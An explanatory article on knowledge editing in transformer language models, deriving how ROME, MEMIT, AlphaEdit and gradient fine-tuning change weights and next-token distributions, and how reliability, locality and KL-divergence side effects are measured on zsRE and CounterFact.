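# Localised weight edits and fine-tuning: how MEMIT and related methods change a language model's output distribution

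## What an edit changes: next-token probabilities, facts and side effects

Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact that a trained language model reproduces, without retraining the whole model. For example, an edit can make a model complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Two kinds of update do this by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A localised weight edit computes a small change to a few chosen weight matrices, usually by solving an equation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, ROME, which writes one fact into one matrix. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights step by step, using gradient descent on a loss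 that falls as the new answer becomes more likely.

The altered matrices also help to produce every other answer the model gives. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The edit had two unintended effects. Once a text had mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it gave higher scores to words related to Rome, such as "Vatican".

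### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Together, these probabilities are called the next-token distribution, or output distribution. To write a sentence, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The models in this field are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues first tried ROME, has 48. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward layer") works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies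 a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. The running sum is the residual stream, and after $L$ layers it equals

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l,$$

where $h^0$ is the starting vector, $a^l$ the attention output of layer $l$ and $m^l$ its MLP output. Anything that an edited MLP adds therefore stays in the sum, where every later layer takes it as input.

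After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This yields one score per token in the vocabulary, the logit $z$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three words, with logits of 1.95 for Paris, 0.69 for London and 0 for Rome. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising only Rome's logit, by 3.58, increases its probability to 0.8 and reduces Paris to 0.156 and London to 0.044. Because the probabilities must sum to one, an edit that makes one word more likely must reduce the total probability of the others. At best, it can preserve the ratios between them, as it does here, because the ratio of Paris to London depends only on the difference between their logits. An update to a weight matrix inside the network can't directly control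 a single logit in this way. It shifts a vector, and the later layers and the output matrix turn that shift into changes across the whole vocabulary.

### The MLP layer as a store of keys and values

Why edit the MLP at all? One reason goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V,$$

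with $x$ the incoming vector, $K$ and $V$ the two matrices and $f$ the nonlinear function. Each row of $K$ works as a pattern detector, whose product with $x$ is large when the text fits the pattern. The matching row of $V$ is a vector that the layer adds to its output in proportion to the fit. On this reading a row of $K$ and its row of $V$ form one memory cell. The model that Geva and colleagues studied, with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, has 4,096 cells in each layer.

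Researchers randomly chose 160 keys and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns the passages shared, and found at least one for every key and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the sixteenth layer responded to text about television shows.

The evidence for the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a distribution over the vocabulary and compared its top token with the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed. In higher layers, agreement reached 3.5 percent, which is far above chance (0.0004 percent) but still small. Single cells also don't usually determine a layer's output. A typical text activates hundreds of cells per layer, and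 in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual cell.

Meng and colleagues used a coarser view for ROME that does not require a fact to sit in any single cell. They treat the second matrix, $W$, as one store. The key $k$ is the entire vector that enters $W$, and the value $v$ is the entire vector that comes out. The store holds a fact if $Wk \approx v$ for the key that the subject's name produces. Work on ROME and its successors uses "key" and "value" in this sense. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a module that forms keys from its input and then adds up the corresponding values, though it presents this as one interpretation among others.

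The matrix view also explains the side effects. An edit replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta$ so that the subject's key returns a new value. For every other key $k'$, the layer now returns $Wk' + \Delta k'$, so its output changes unless $\Delta k'$ is zero. Texts about similar subjects tend to produce similar keys, so an edit to one subject can also change the output for others like it. MEMIT's formula chooses $\Delta$ to keep these changes small over a large sample of ordinary text, but the output for any given sentence can still change.

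### What counts as a good edit

An edit request consists of a subject, a relation and a new object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, baseball) in the MEMIT paper. The subject and relation are written as a prompt, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the target token is the first token of the new answer. Requests have a direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require two separate edits. Requests in a set must also not conflict, so a set cannot give Jordan two new sports.

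Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of what goes wrong in knowledge editing, define three measures of success:

- Reliability is the share of requests for which the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Many papers call it efficacy.
- Generalisation is the same share for rephrased prompts, such as "What sport does he play professionally?"
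- Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts on which behaviour stays as it was. Magic Johnson should still play basketball.

A fourth measure, capability, covers skills unrelated to the edited facts. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), which proposes a form of fine-tuning meant to limit side effects, averages scores on five tests: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), open questions (NQ-Open), sentiment classification (SST-2) and translation (WMT16).

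Reliability, generalisation and locality scores mean little on their own. A model that answers "baseball" to every question about sport has perfect reliability and generalisation, and an unedited model has perfect locality in the sense that none of its answers have changed. Papers also measure locality differently. In the MEMIT paper, a prompt passes if the model favours the *correct* answer, and unedited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scores only 83.5 percent. Jeong and colleagues measure whether the answer is *unchanged*, so an unedited model scores 100. For GPT-J, a locality of 75 is therefore 8.5 points below the unedited model on the MEMIT scale and 25 points below it on the KLOD scale.

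### Two datasets: zsRE and CounterFact

Most experiments take their edit requests from one of two datasets. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of real facts phrased as questions. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the answer, 1958. It also includes a reworded version of the question to test generalisation and, to test locality, a question picked at random from elsewhere in the dataset, about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. Since the facts are true, a model may get them right before editing. In the MEMIT paper, unedited GPT-J answered 26 percent of a 10,000-fact sample correctly.

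Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, for the ROME paper. Each record requests a deliberately false edit, such as changing the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. A false answer usually starts with a low probability, so if it ends with a high one, the edit is very likely the cause. Each record also has two rephrased prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the relation and the original answer. For Gazi University, these subjects include AnadoluJet and the Turkish Historical Society, and the edited model should still place them all in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours because their internal vectors lie close to the subject's, which makes them the most likely to be changed unintentionally by an edit.

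The measured locality of an edit depends heavily on the test prompts. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, the locality score on zsRE fell from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered it from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The zsRE score measures whether the right answer is the model's top choice, while the CounterFact score only compares the probabilities of two answers. For example, an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow succeeds if the model then finds Glasgow more probable, and a neighbourhood prompt passes if Ankara is still the more probable of the two. The CounterFact score therefore doesn't register a jump in the probability of a third word, like "Vatican" in the Louvre example.

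### Scoring long answers and making many edits

Answers often have several tokens, and the score then depends on which earlier answer tokens are in the model's input when it predicts the next one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes teacher forcing, in which the evaluator joins the question and the correct answer into one input and gets a prediction for every answer token in a single pass. If the answer is "16 August 1975" and the model gets "16" wrong, the input still contains the correct "16" when the model predicts "August". In ordinary use, known as autoregressive decoding, the wrong token stays in the text and can cause errors in later tokens.

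Teacher forcing overstates how well editing methods work. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared it with autoregressive decoding, holding everything else equal, and found that every method was less reliable under autoregressive decoding. Reliability fell most for the methods that were already weakest. Evaluation practice has begun to change in response. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats autoregressive decoding as a core measure. Jeong and colleagues report it as a supplement, but still use teacher forcing for their main reliability and generalisation figures.

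The number of edits also matters, as does whether they are made in a batch or in sequence. In batch editing, one computation handles many requests together; Meng and colleagues ran MEMIT on up to 10,000. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so small unintended shifts can add up. ROME edits one fact at a time, so it can only make multiple edits sequentially. The terms are used more loosely for fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues go through 3,000 requests several times in shuffled groups and call this sequential editing.

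### Measuring change across the whole distribution

A count of right answers registers a shift only when one answer overtakes another. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes in every token. For an old distribution $P$ and a new one $P^*$ it is

$$D(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)},$$

the average of the log ratio between old and new probability, with each token weighted by its old probability. The unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues apply it to neighbourhood prompts, where nothing should change and every nat counts as a side effect.

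A successful edit has to change the distribution on the edited prompt itself, so the divergence there should not be zero. In the three-word example, Rome rises from 0.1 to 0.8, while Paris and London keep their old ratio of 7 to 2. The divergence is $0.7\ln 4.5 + 0.2\ln 4.5 + 0.1\ln 0.125 \approx 1.15$ nats, all of it intended.

Jeong and colleagues separate the wanted from the unwanted part by means of the non-target distribution: remove the target token, then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Before the edit this gives Paris 0.778 and London 0.222. The ideal edit leaves both figures as they are, so the KL divergence of the non-target distribution is zero. Compare an edit that gets Rome to the same 0.8 but pushes Paris below London:

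| | Before | Ideal edit | Uneven edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome (target) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.156 | 0.05 |
| London | 0.20 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence from "before", all tokens (nats) | 0 | 1.15 | 1.70 |
| KL divergence from "before", non-target tokens (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

The two edits are equally reliable. The full divergence is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the 1.15 nats needed to raise the target's probability. The second is the old probability of all non-target tokens times the non-target divergence, $0.9 \times 0.61 \approx 0.55$ nats. The uneven edit differs from the ideal one only in the second part.

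"Ideal" is a convention here. If the Louvre were in Rome, "Italy" would be a better continuation of "The Louvre is in" than it was before, so a model that raised its probability would increase its non-target divergence without making a mistake. Some of the change measured on the edited prompt may therefore be sensible, but a change on a prompt about Obama's birthplace would not be. The comparison between localised weight edits and fine-tuning therefore depends on which makes the new answer likely wherever it belongs while changing the least elsewhere.

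## Derivations: how ROME and MEMIT compute a weight change

MEMIT turns a list of edit requests into new weights in two stages. For each request, it first uses gradient descent to find an internal vector that makes the new answer likely. It then uses linear algebra to change a few weight matrices so that the model produces roughly that vector on its own. ROME works the same way, but edits one fact and changes one matrix. The second stage uses only vectors inside the network, not output probabilities, and most of the criticism of these methods concerns what is lost between the two stages.

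### Choosing the layers by causal tracing

To decide which matrices to edit, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, a procedure from the ROME paper that estimates how much each internal state contributes to a correct answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every hidden state, meaning the residual stream at each token and layer.
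2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary starting vectors, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one saved state back at one token and one layer and lets the computation continue from there.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. This difference is the main reason for editing MLP matrices.

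For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-J with 501 facts. They then ran it again with the MLPs at the last subject token frozen in their corrupted state, which removes any effect a restored state has through later MLPs. The difference between the two runs was large in the lower layers and shrank after layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, while ROME edits only layer 5.

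In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that tracing follows how the model recalls the old answer, while an edit has to promote a new one. They therefore apply MEMIT's update to a group of high layers as well as low ones. Experiments have since tested directly whether tracing finds the best layer to edit. The equations below work for any choice of layer.

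### Searching for a hidden state that gives the new answer

Take the request that Michael Jordan should play baseball. Let $h_i^L$ be the hidden state for request $i$ at the last edited layer $L$ (layer 8 in GPT-J) and at the last token of the subject, "Jordan". MEMIT looks for a vector $\delta_i$ which, added to this state, makes the model answer "baseball":

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\ln \mathbb{P}_{h_i^L+\delta}\left[\,o_i \mid x_j \oplus p_i\,\right], \qquad z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i .$$

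Here $p_i$ is the prompt, $o_i$ the new answer, and $x_j$ one of $P$ random pieces of text placed in front of the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on a particular context. The subscript on $\mathbb{P}$ means the model runs with the altered state instead of the original. All the weights stay fixed during the search. On GPT-J the search takes 25 gradient steps, and Meng and colleagues cap the length of $\delta_i$ at three quarters of the length of $h_i^L$, which still allows a large change to the state.

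This search takes most of MEMIT's running time, although papers often describe MEMIT as a closed-form method. For 10,000 edits on GPT-J, the search took about 6.5 hours, and all the weight updates together took 0.9 hours.

A search that only rewards "baseball" could settle on a vector that makes the model treat Michael Jordan as a baseball stadium. ROME's loss therefore has a second term, a KL divergence on the prompt "Michael Jordan is a":

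$$D\left(\mathbb{P}_{z}\left[\,\cdot \mid p'\,\right] \,\middle\|\, \mathbb{P}\left[\,\cdot \mid p'\,\right]\right).$$

Meng and colleagues call the problem "essence drift", and their code for GPT-J multiplies the divergence term by 0.0625. The loss printed in the MEMIT paper omits this term, but *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) and *DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both include it when they write out MEMIT's loss. The new distribution comes first in the divergence, so each token is weighted by its probability after the change. The term therefore penalises tokens that become newly likely more than tokens that become less likely.

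This penalty is the only part of MEMIT that uses output probabilities other than that of the requested answer. It covers one prompt about the edited subject and none about Magic Johnson. It is also computed on a model with a vector inserted by hand, which differs slightly from the model that the weight update later produces.

### Dividing the change among the layers

The network now has to arrive at $z_i$ without help. MEMIT divides the work among the edited layers, because earlier research had linked smaller parameter changes to more robust edits. Layer $l$ gets the share

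$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}.$$

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layer 3 first and assigns it a sixth of the required shift. It updates that layer's matrix, runs the model again and measures how far $h_i^L$ still is from $z_i$. It then assigns layer 4 a fifth of the remaining shift, layer 5 a quarter of what remains after that, and so on until layer 8 gets everything that is left. If every layer delivered its full share, each would contribute a sixth of the original shift. *MetaKE* (2026) keeps this scheme and, for layers that aren't consecutive, divides the remaining shift by the number of layers still to be edited.

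MEMIT also computes a key for the subject at each layer, taking it at the subject's last token and averaging it over several random prefixes. In an autoregressive transformer, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The key for "Michael Jordan" is the same whether the text goes on to his sport, his birthplace or his wife, so the edited layer returns its new value in all these cases. Later layers have to use the altered part only when the question concerns sport, which is why the penalty on "Michael Jordan is a" matters.

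### From least squares to a weight update

Suppose there are $u$ requests. At one layer, put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their shares $r_i^l$ as the columns of a matrix $R$. The current matrix $W$ returns $WK$ for these keys and should return $V = WK + R$. The layer should also go on returning its old values for a large set of other keys, the columns of $K_0$. With a change $\Delta$, the total squared error is

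$$\left\|(W+\Delta)K - V\right\|^2 + \left\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - WK_0\right\|^2 = \left\|\Delta K - R\right\|^2 + \left\|\Delta K_0\right\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the layer's outputs are from the new values, and the second measures how far its other outputs move. This equation follows if we take the old values to be whatever $W$ returns now. Meng and colleagues instead assume that training left $W$ as the least-squares solution for the facts already stored, but that assumption isn't necessary.

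At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero:

$$(\Delta K - R)K^{\top} + \Delta K_0K_0^{\top} = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms with $\Delta$ and writing $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^{\top}$ gives

$$\Delta\,(C_0 + KK^{\top}) = RK^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = RK^{\top}(C_0 + KK^{\top})^{-1}.$$

This is the MEMIT update. Its factors act on an incoming vector from right to left. They first convert the vector into a weight for each of the $u$ edited keys, discounting directions in which ordinary keys are common. They then add the corresponding columns of $R$, scaled by these weights, to the output.

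Nobody can list every key a model has learned to use, but the formula needs only the matrix $C_0$. Meng and colleagues estimate it as

$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^{\top}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries, so the matrix has 6,400 rows and columns. It records how strongly ordinary text activates each direction in the space of keys.

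A sum over $N$ keys equals $N$ times their mean, so $\lambda$ acts as the number of old keys. The usual value of 15,000 gives old knowledge the weight of 15,000 typical keys, compared with one key for each edit. When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on GPT-J, locality and fluency improved steadily while reliability and generalisation fell. The combined score peaked near $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

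### ROME as the exact version for one fact

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that ROME and MEMIT minimise the same disturbance to old keys. They differ in how they treat the new fact. MEMIT adds the error on the new fact to the loss, whereas ROME requires that error to be zero:

$$\min_{\Delta}\left\|\Delta K_0\right\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k = r .$$

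A Lagrange multiplier for the constraint leads to a solution of the form $\Delta = a\,k^{\top}C_0^{-1}$ for some vector $a$, and the constraint fixes $a$. For a single fact in a single layer, the two updates are then

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{r\,k^{\top}C_0^{-1}}{q}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = \frac{r\,k^{\top}C_0^{-1}}{1+q}, \qquad q = k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k .$$

The two weight changes are the same matrix up to a scale factor. At the edited key, ROME's change adds all of $r$ to the output, while MEMIT's adds the fraction $q/(1+q)$ of $r$.

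For any other key $k'$, both updates move the layer's output along the same vector $r$, by an amount proportional to $k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k'$. In a toy layer whose keys have two entries, if $C_0$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 and the edited key is $(2, 2)$, then $q = 5$. The table shows the fraction of $r$ that this edit adds to the output for three keys.

| Key | ROME | MEMIT | MEMIT, $\lambda$ ten times larger |
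|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the edited fact | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| (2, 1), a similar subject | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| (2, 0), a less similar subject | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

In every column, the similar subject receives 60 percent as much of the change as the edited subject. So for one fact in one layer, $\lambda$ controls the strength of an edit but not its selectivity. A larger $\lambda$ changes similar subjects less only because it weakens the whole edit. With many facts in a batch, $\lambda$ also changes how the edits trade off against each other.

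Gupta and colleagues compared the two objectives on 1,000 single edits from CounterFact, restricting both methods to one layer and using a stabilised version of ROME. Both methods had a combined score of 92.34 on GPT-J. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.57 and MEMIT 89.51, and on Llama-2 7B, ROME scored 91.69 and MEMIT 90.86. The largest gap was in generalisation on Llama-2, where ROME scored 96.7 and MEMIT 91.7. This fits the formulas, since MEMIT's update is weaker.

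The exact constraint also extends to batches. Gupta and colleagues named the result EMMET:

$$\Delta_{\text{EMMET}} = R\,(K^{\top}C_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^{\top}C_0^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and column per edit. When two subjects have almost the same key but need different values, the matrix becomes nearly impossible to invert, and small numerical errors grow very large. The researchers therefore added 0.1 to each diagonal entry before inverting it. EMMET then no longer enforces the constraint exactly, and its formula becomes, by a standard matrix identity, MEMIT's with $0.1\,C_0$ in place of $C_0$. So it is unsurprising that the two methods performed similarly in batches of up to 10,000 edits.

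The comparison also tested the formula separately from spreading an edit over several layers. When it edited only one layer, MEMIT worked for batches of up to 256 edits on Llama-2, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J. In larger batches, spreading improved the results on the two GPT models but not on Llama-2.

### AlphaEdit: editing only where old keys are weak

MEMIT allows some change in the layer's outputs for old keys so that it can fit the new facts better. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to eliminate that change. If $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then $(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, and the layer returns exactly its old values for every preserved key. Fang and colleagues describe such a $\Delta$ as lying in the null space of $K_0$.

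To find it, they split $K_0K_0^{\top}$ into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in key space. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the preserved keys extend along it. AlphaEdit keeps the directions with eigenvalues near zero and puts them in the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. The matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$ then removes everything outside those directions. The method looks for the best change of the form $\Delta P$, and no longer needs a separate term for old knowledge:

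$$\min_{\Delta}\left\|(W+\Delta P)K - V\right\|^2 + \left\|\Delta P\right\|^2 + \left\|\Delta PK_p\right\|^2 .$$

The second term keeps the change small. The third protects facts from earlier rounds of editing, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. The solution resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + KK^{\top}P + I)^{-1}.$$

MEMIT penalises weight changes along each eigenvector in proportion to its eigenvalue. AlphaEdit allows no change along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are above a cut-off, and penalises changes along all the others equally.

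The cut-off weakens the guarantee. Gupta and colleagues note that $C_0$ is invertible in practice, because researchers sample far more keys than a key has entries. An invertible matrix has no null space apart from zero, so an exact projection would block every edit. Fang and colleagues avoid this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Old outputs can then change slightly. If $\varepsilon$ is the cut-off, the total squared change over the preserved keys is at most $\varepsilon\left\|\Delta P\right\|^2$. This limit rises as edits accumulate and the total weight change grows. *BetaEdit* (2026), which presents a later null-space method, reports measurements on Llama 3 8B in which the change to old outputs grew with further edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

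The method also gives little protection to a fact whose key points in a direction that is rare in the sample. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes, it computes the null space once, from that fixed set of preserved knowledge.

### What the equations guarantee

For a given fit to the new facts, MEMIT's update disturbs one layer's output as little as possible on average over the sampled keys. The formula for a single fact puts a number on this. The disturbance $\left\|\Delta K_0\right\|^2$ equals $\lambda$ times the mean squared change in output for an ordinary key, and it works out at $\left\|r\right\|^2q/(1+q)^2$, which can't exceed $\left\|r\right\|^2/4$. So

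$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\Delta k\right\|^2 \le \frac{\left\|r\right\|^2}{4\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 15,000, the root-mean-square change for an ordinary key is at most 1/245 of the length of $r$, so one edit barely changes that layer's output on average text.

For a batch, the same calculation replaces $\left\|r\right\|^2$ with its sum over all the requests. For 10,000 facts with residuals of equal length, the upper bound on the typical change rises to 41 percent of one residual. The actual change may be much smaller, but at this scale the algebra alone no longer shows that it is small.

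An average can also hide large changes for particular keys. Ordinary Wikipedia text contains few keys like Michael Jordan's, so a large change for other basketball players adds almost nothing to the mean. In the toy example, the similar subject receives more than half of the edit even though the update is optimal under the stated loss. Neighbourhood prompts test similar subjects like these, whose keys have the least weight in the average.

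Nor do the equations extend beyond the edited layer. Its output passes through attention, further MLPs and normalisation, none of which appear in the least-squares problem. Suppose that a change reaches the end of the network as a vector $g$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of Paris and London shifts by

$$(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{London}})\cdot g ,$$

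where $w_{\text{Paris}}$ and $w_{\text{London}}$ are the two words' rows in the output matrix. A short $g$ can reverse the order of two words if it points along the difference between their rows. A long one at right angles to that difference leaves their ratio alone. The least-squares loss counts only the length of the change at the edited layer. A small loss there is therefore no guarantee of a small KL divergence in the next-token distribution, and AlphaEdit's projection has the same limitation for any key outside its sample.

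### How much of the intended change arrives

Chen and colleagues give two conditions under which an edit spread over several layers would reach the target $z_i$ exactly. Each layer must add its full share at the edited key, and that addition must reach layer $L$ unaltered.

The first condition fails because the least-squares formula balances the new output against preserving old ones, so a layer produces only part of the intended change, as the single-fact case shows. The second fails because the altered input also changes the attention and MLP outputs of the layers in between, which turns the added vector away from its intended direction.

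Recomputing the remaining shift before each layer corrects some of the shortfall. If each of GPT-J's six edited layers produced exactly half its share and nothing was lost on the way, 23 percent of the shift would still be missing at the end. Chen and colleagues measured the shortfall on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact for AlphaEdit, which uses the same rule to spread the shift across layers. About a third of the shift was still missing after updates to layers 4 to 8, and more was missing when they edited fewer layers.

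Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the update by multiplying the finished weight changes by a constant. Reliability and generalisation moved in the opposite direction to locality, and the best combined score came at 0.9, slightly weaker than the standard update. The missing third is therefore not simply lost performance, because the search usually pushes $z_i$ further than the answer requires, and an edit can succeed without reaching $z_i$.

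In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise the sharing rule. They inserted each layer's share directly into the model, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 1, and the first layer's by less than 0.1. When they ran a separate gradient search at each layer, the resulting vectors raised it by nearly 1 at every layer.

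The contrast is less damaging than it seems, because the first layer's share is only a fifth or a sixth of the full shift and MEMIT never uses it alone. The shares also point in a different direction from the vectors found by separate searches, and the difference grows with distance from the last layer. This is a better sign of trouble, because dividing a vector by a number can't correct its direction.

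Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error in the weights, and conclude that the error grows with the distance from the last layer, the batch size and the number of earlier edits. They acknowledge that a rising upper bound doesn't prove a rising error. The argument about earlier edits also has a problem, because the keys of those edits enter the formula inside a matrix inverse, where larger values tend to lower the bound.

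### Repairs, from repeated edits to training the weights

Baghel and colleagues run MEMIT repeatedly without changing it. Each round searches for new target vectors in the model produced by the previous round. They stop when the hidden state that the model actually reaches predicts the new answers about as well as the one found by the search. They measure this by the average of one over the answer's probability, and the two values may differ by at most 1. After one round of 1,000 edits on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was the model's top choice for 79 percent of requests, and after four rounds this rose to 99.7 percent. Over the same rounds, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts, which concern other subjects, fell from 75 to 68.7 percent.

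To reduce these unwanted changes, Baghel and colleagues add a neighbouring fact to the search. When an edit changes the maker of the iPad to Honda, for example, the loss is also lower for a vector that leaves Apple as the maker of the iPhone 11. Adding one such neighbour per edit reduced unwanted changes by up to 6 percentage points. The gain is small, but the search now uses a second subject's output probabilities, which the original method doesn't do.

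Li and colleagues drop the sharing rule. Their method, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the chosen range and runs a separate gradient search for each. They added it to MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods, and report an average improvement of 35.59 percent across twelve sequential-editing experiments. This average doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the sharing rule, because BLUE changes both the number of layers edited and how their targets are found. BLUE also needs two gradient searches per fact, and the search was already the slowest part.

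*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) searches for a target only at the first edited layer, then runs the model forward from there and records the resulting states as targets for the later layers. These targets are consistent with each other because they come from a single run, and the method adds almost no computation. The paper acknowledges that most of the editing effort still falls on the earlier layers. Chen and colleagues also found that layers missed these targets by almost the same margin as MEMIT's. Better targets don't fix this shortfall because a layer's least-squares update still makes only part of the intended change.

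DOW-KE, Chen and colleagues' method, uses gradient descent to optimise the weight changes in all the edited layers at once, without an intermediate target. Its objective is the probability of the new answer, and it runs the complete model at every step. If a change's effect weakens as it passes through the network, the loss reflects this and later steps can correct it. In the researchers' own tests of sequential editing, DOW-KE had the best combined score in five of six pairings of model and dataset.

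This is already close to fine-tuning a few layers, except that gradient descent in DOW-KE sets only what a layer adds to its output. The keys of the edited facts and the statistics of the preserved ones determine in advance which inputs can trigger the addition. LOKI, another 2026 method that Chen and colleagues discuss, removes that restriction and trains the whole matrix within a null-space constraint.

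## Derivations: what gradient fine-tuning does to the same layer and to the probabilities

Fine-tuning can change the same matrix $W$ that ROME and MEMIT edit, and all three methods pair output directions with input directions. The input directions determine which other texts the edit affects. ROME and MEMIT adjust the input directions to allow for the keys that ordinary text produces, but gradient descent on the new fact alone does not.

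### The gradient as error vectors times keys

Let the layer return $v = Wk$ for a key $k$, and let $\ell$ be the training loss. Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the output of the network backwards, gives the error vector $e = \partial \ell/\partial v$. Each entry of $e$ says how fast the loss would rise if that entry of the layer's output rose. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $k_j$ and affects only $v_i$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to it is $e_ik_j$. The full gradient is therefore the outer product $ek^{\top}$ or, over all token positions $t$ in all training examples,

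$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t e_t k_t^{\top}.$$

A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta = -\eta\sum_t e_tk_t^{\top}$. For any other key $k'$, the layer's output then moves by

$$\Delta k' = -\eta\sum_t e_t\,(k_t\cdot k').$$

The effect of fine-tuning on another text grows with the dot product of the two texts' keys, $k^{\top}k'$. In ROME's and MEMIT's updates for a single fact, the corresponding quantity is $k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k'$, which gives less weight to directions in which old keys have large components.

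The gradient also differs from the ROME and MEMIT updates in summing over token positions. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", ROME and MEMIT use one key, taken at "Jordan". The gradient has a term for every token at which the layer's output can influence the answer, including "sport" and "of". The same words follow Magic Johnson's name in a neighbourhood prompt, where their keys may be similar. Fine-tuning can therefore change the answer for Magic Johnson through the shared wording, even if the two subjects have quite different keys.

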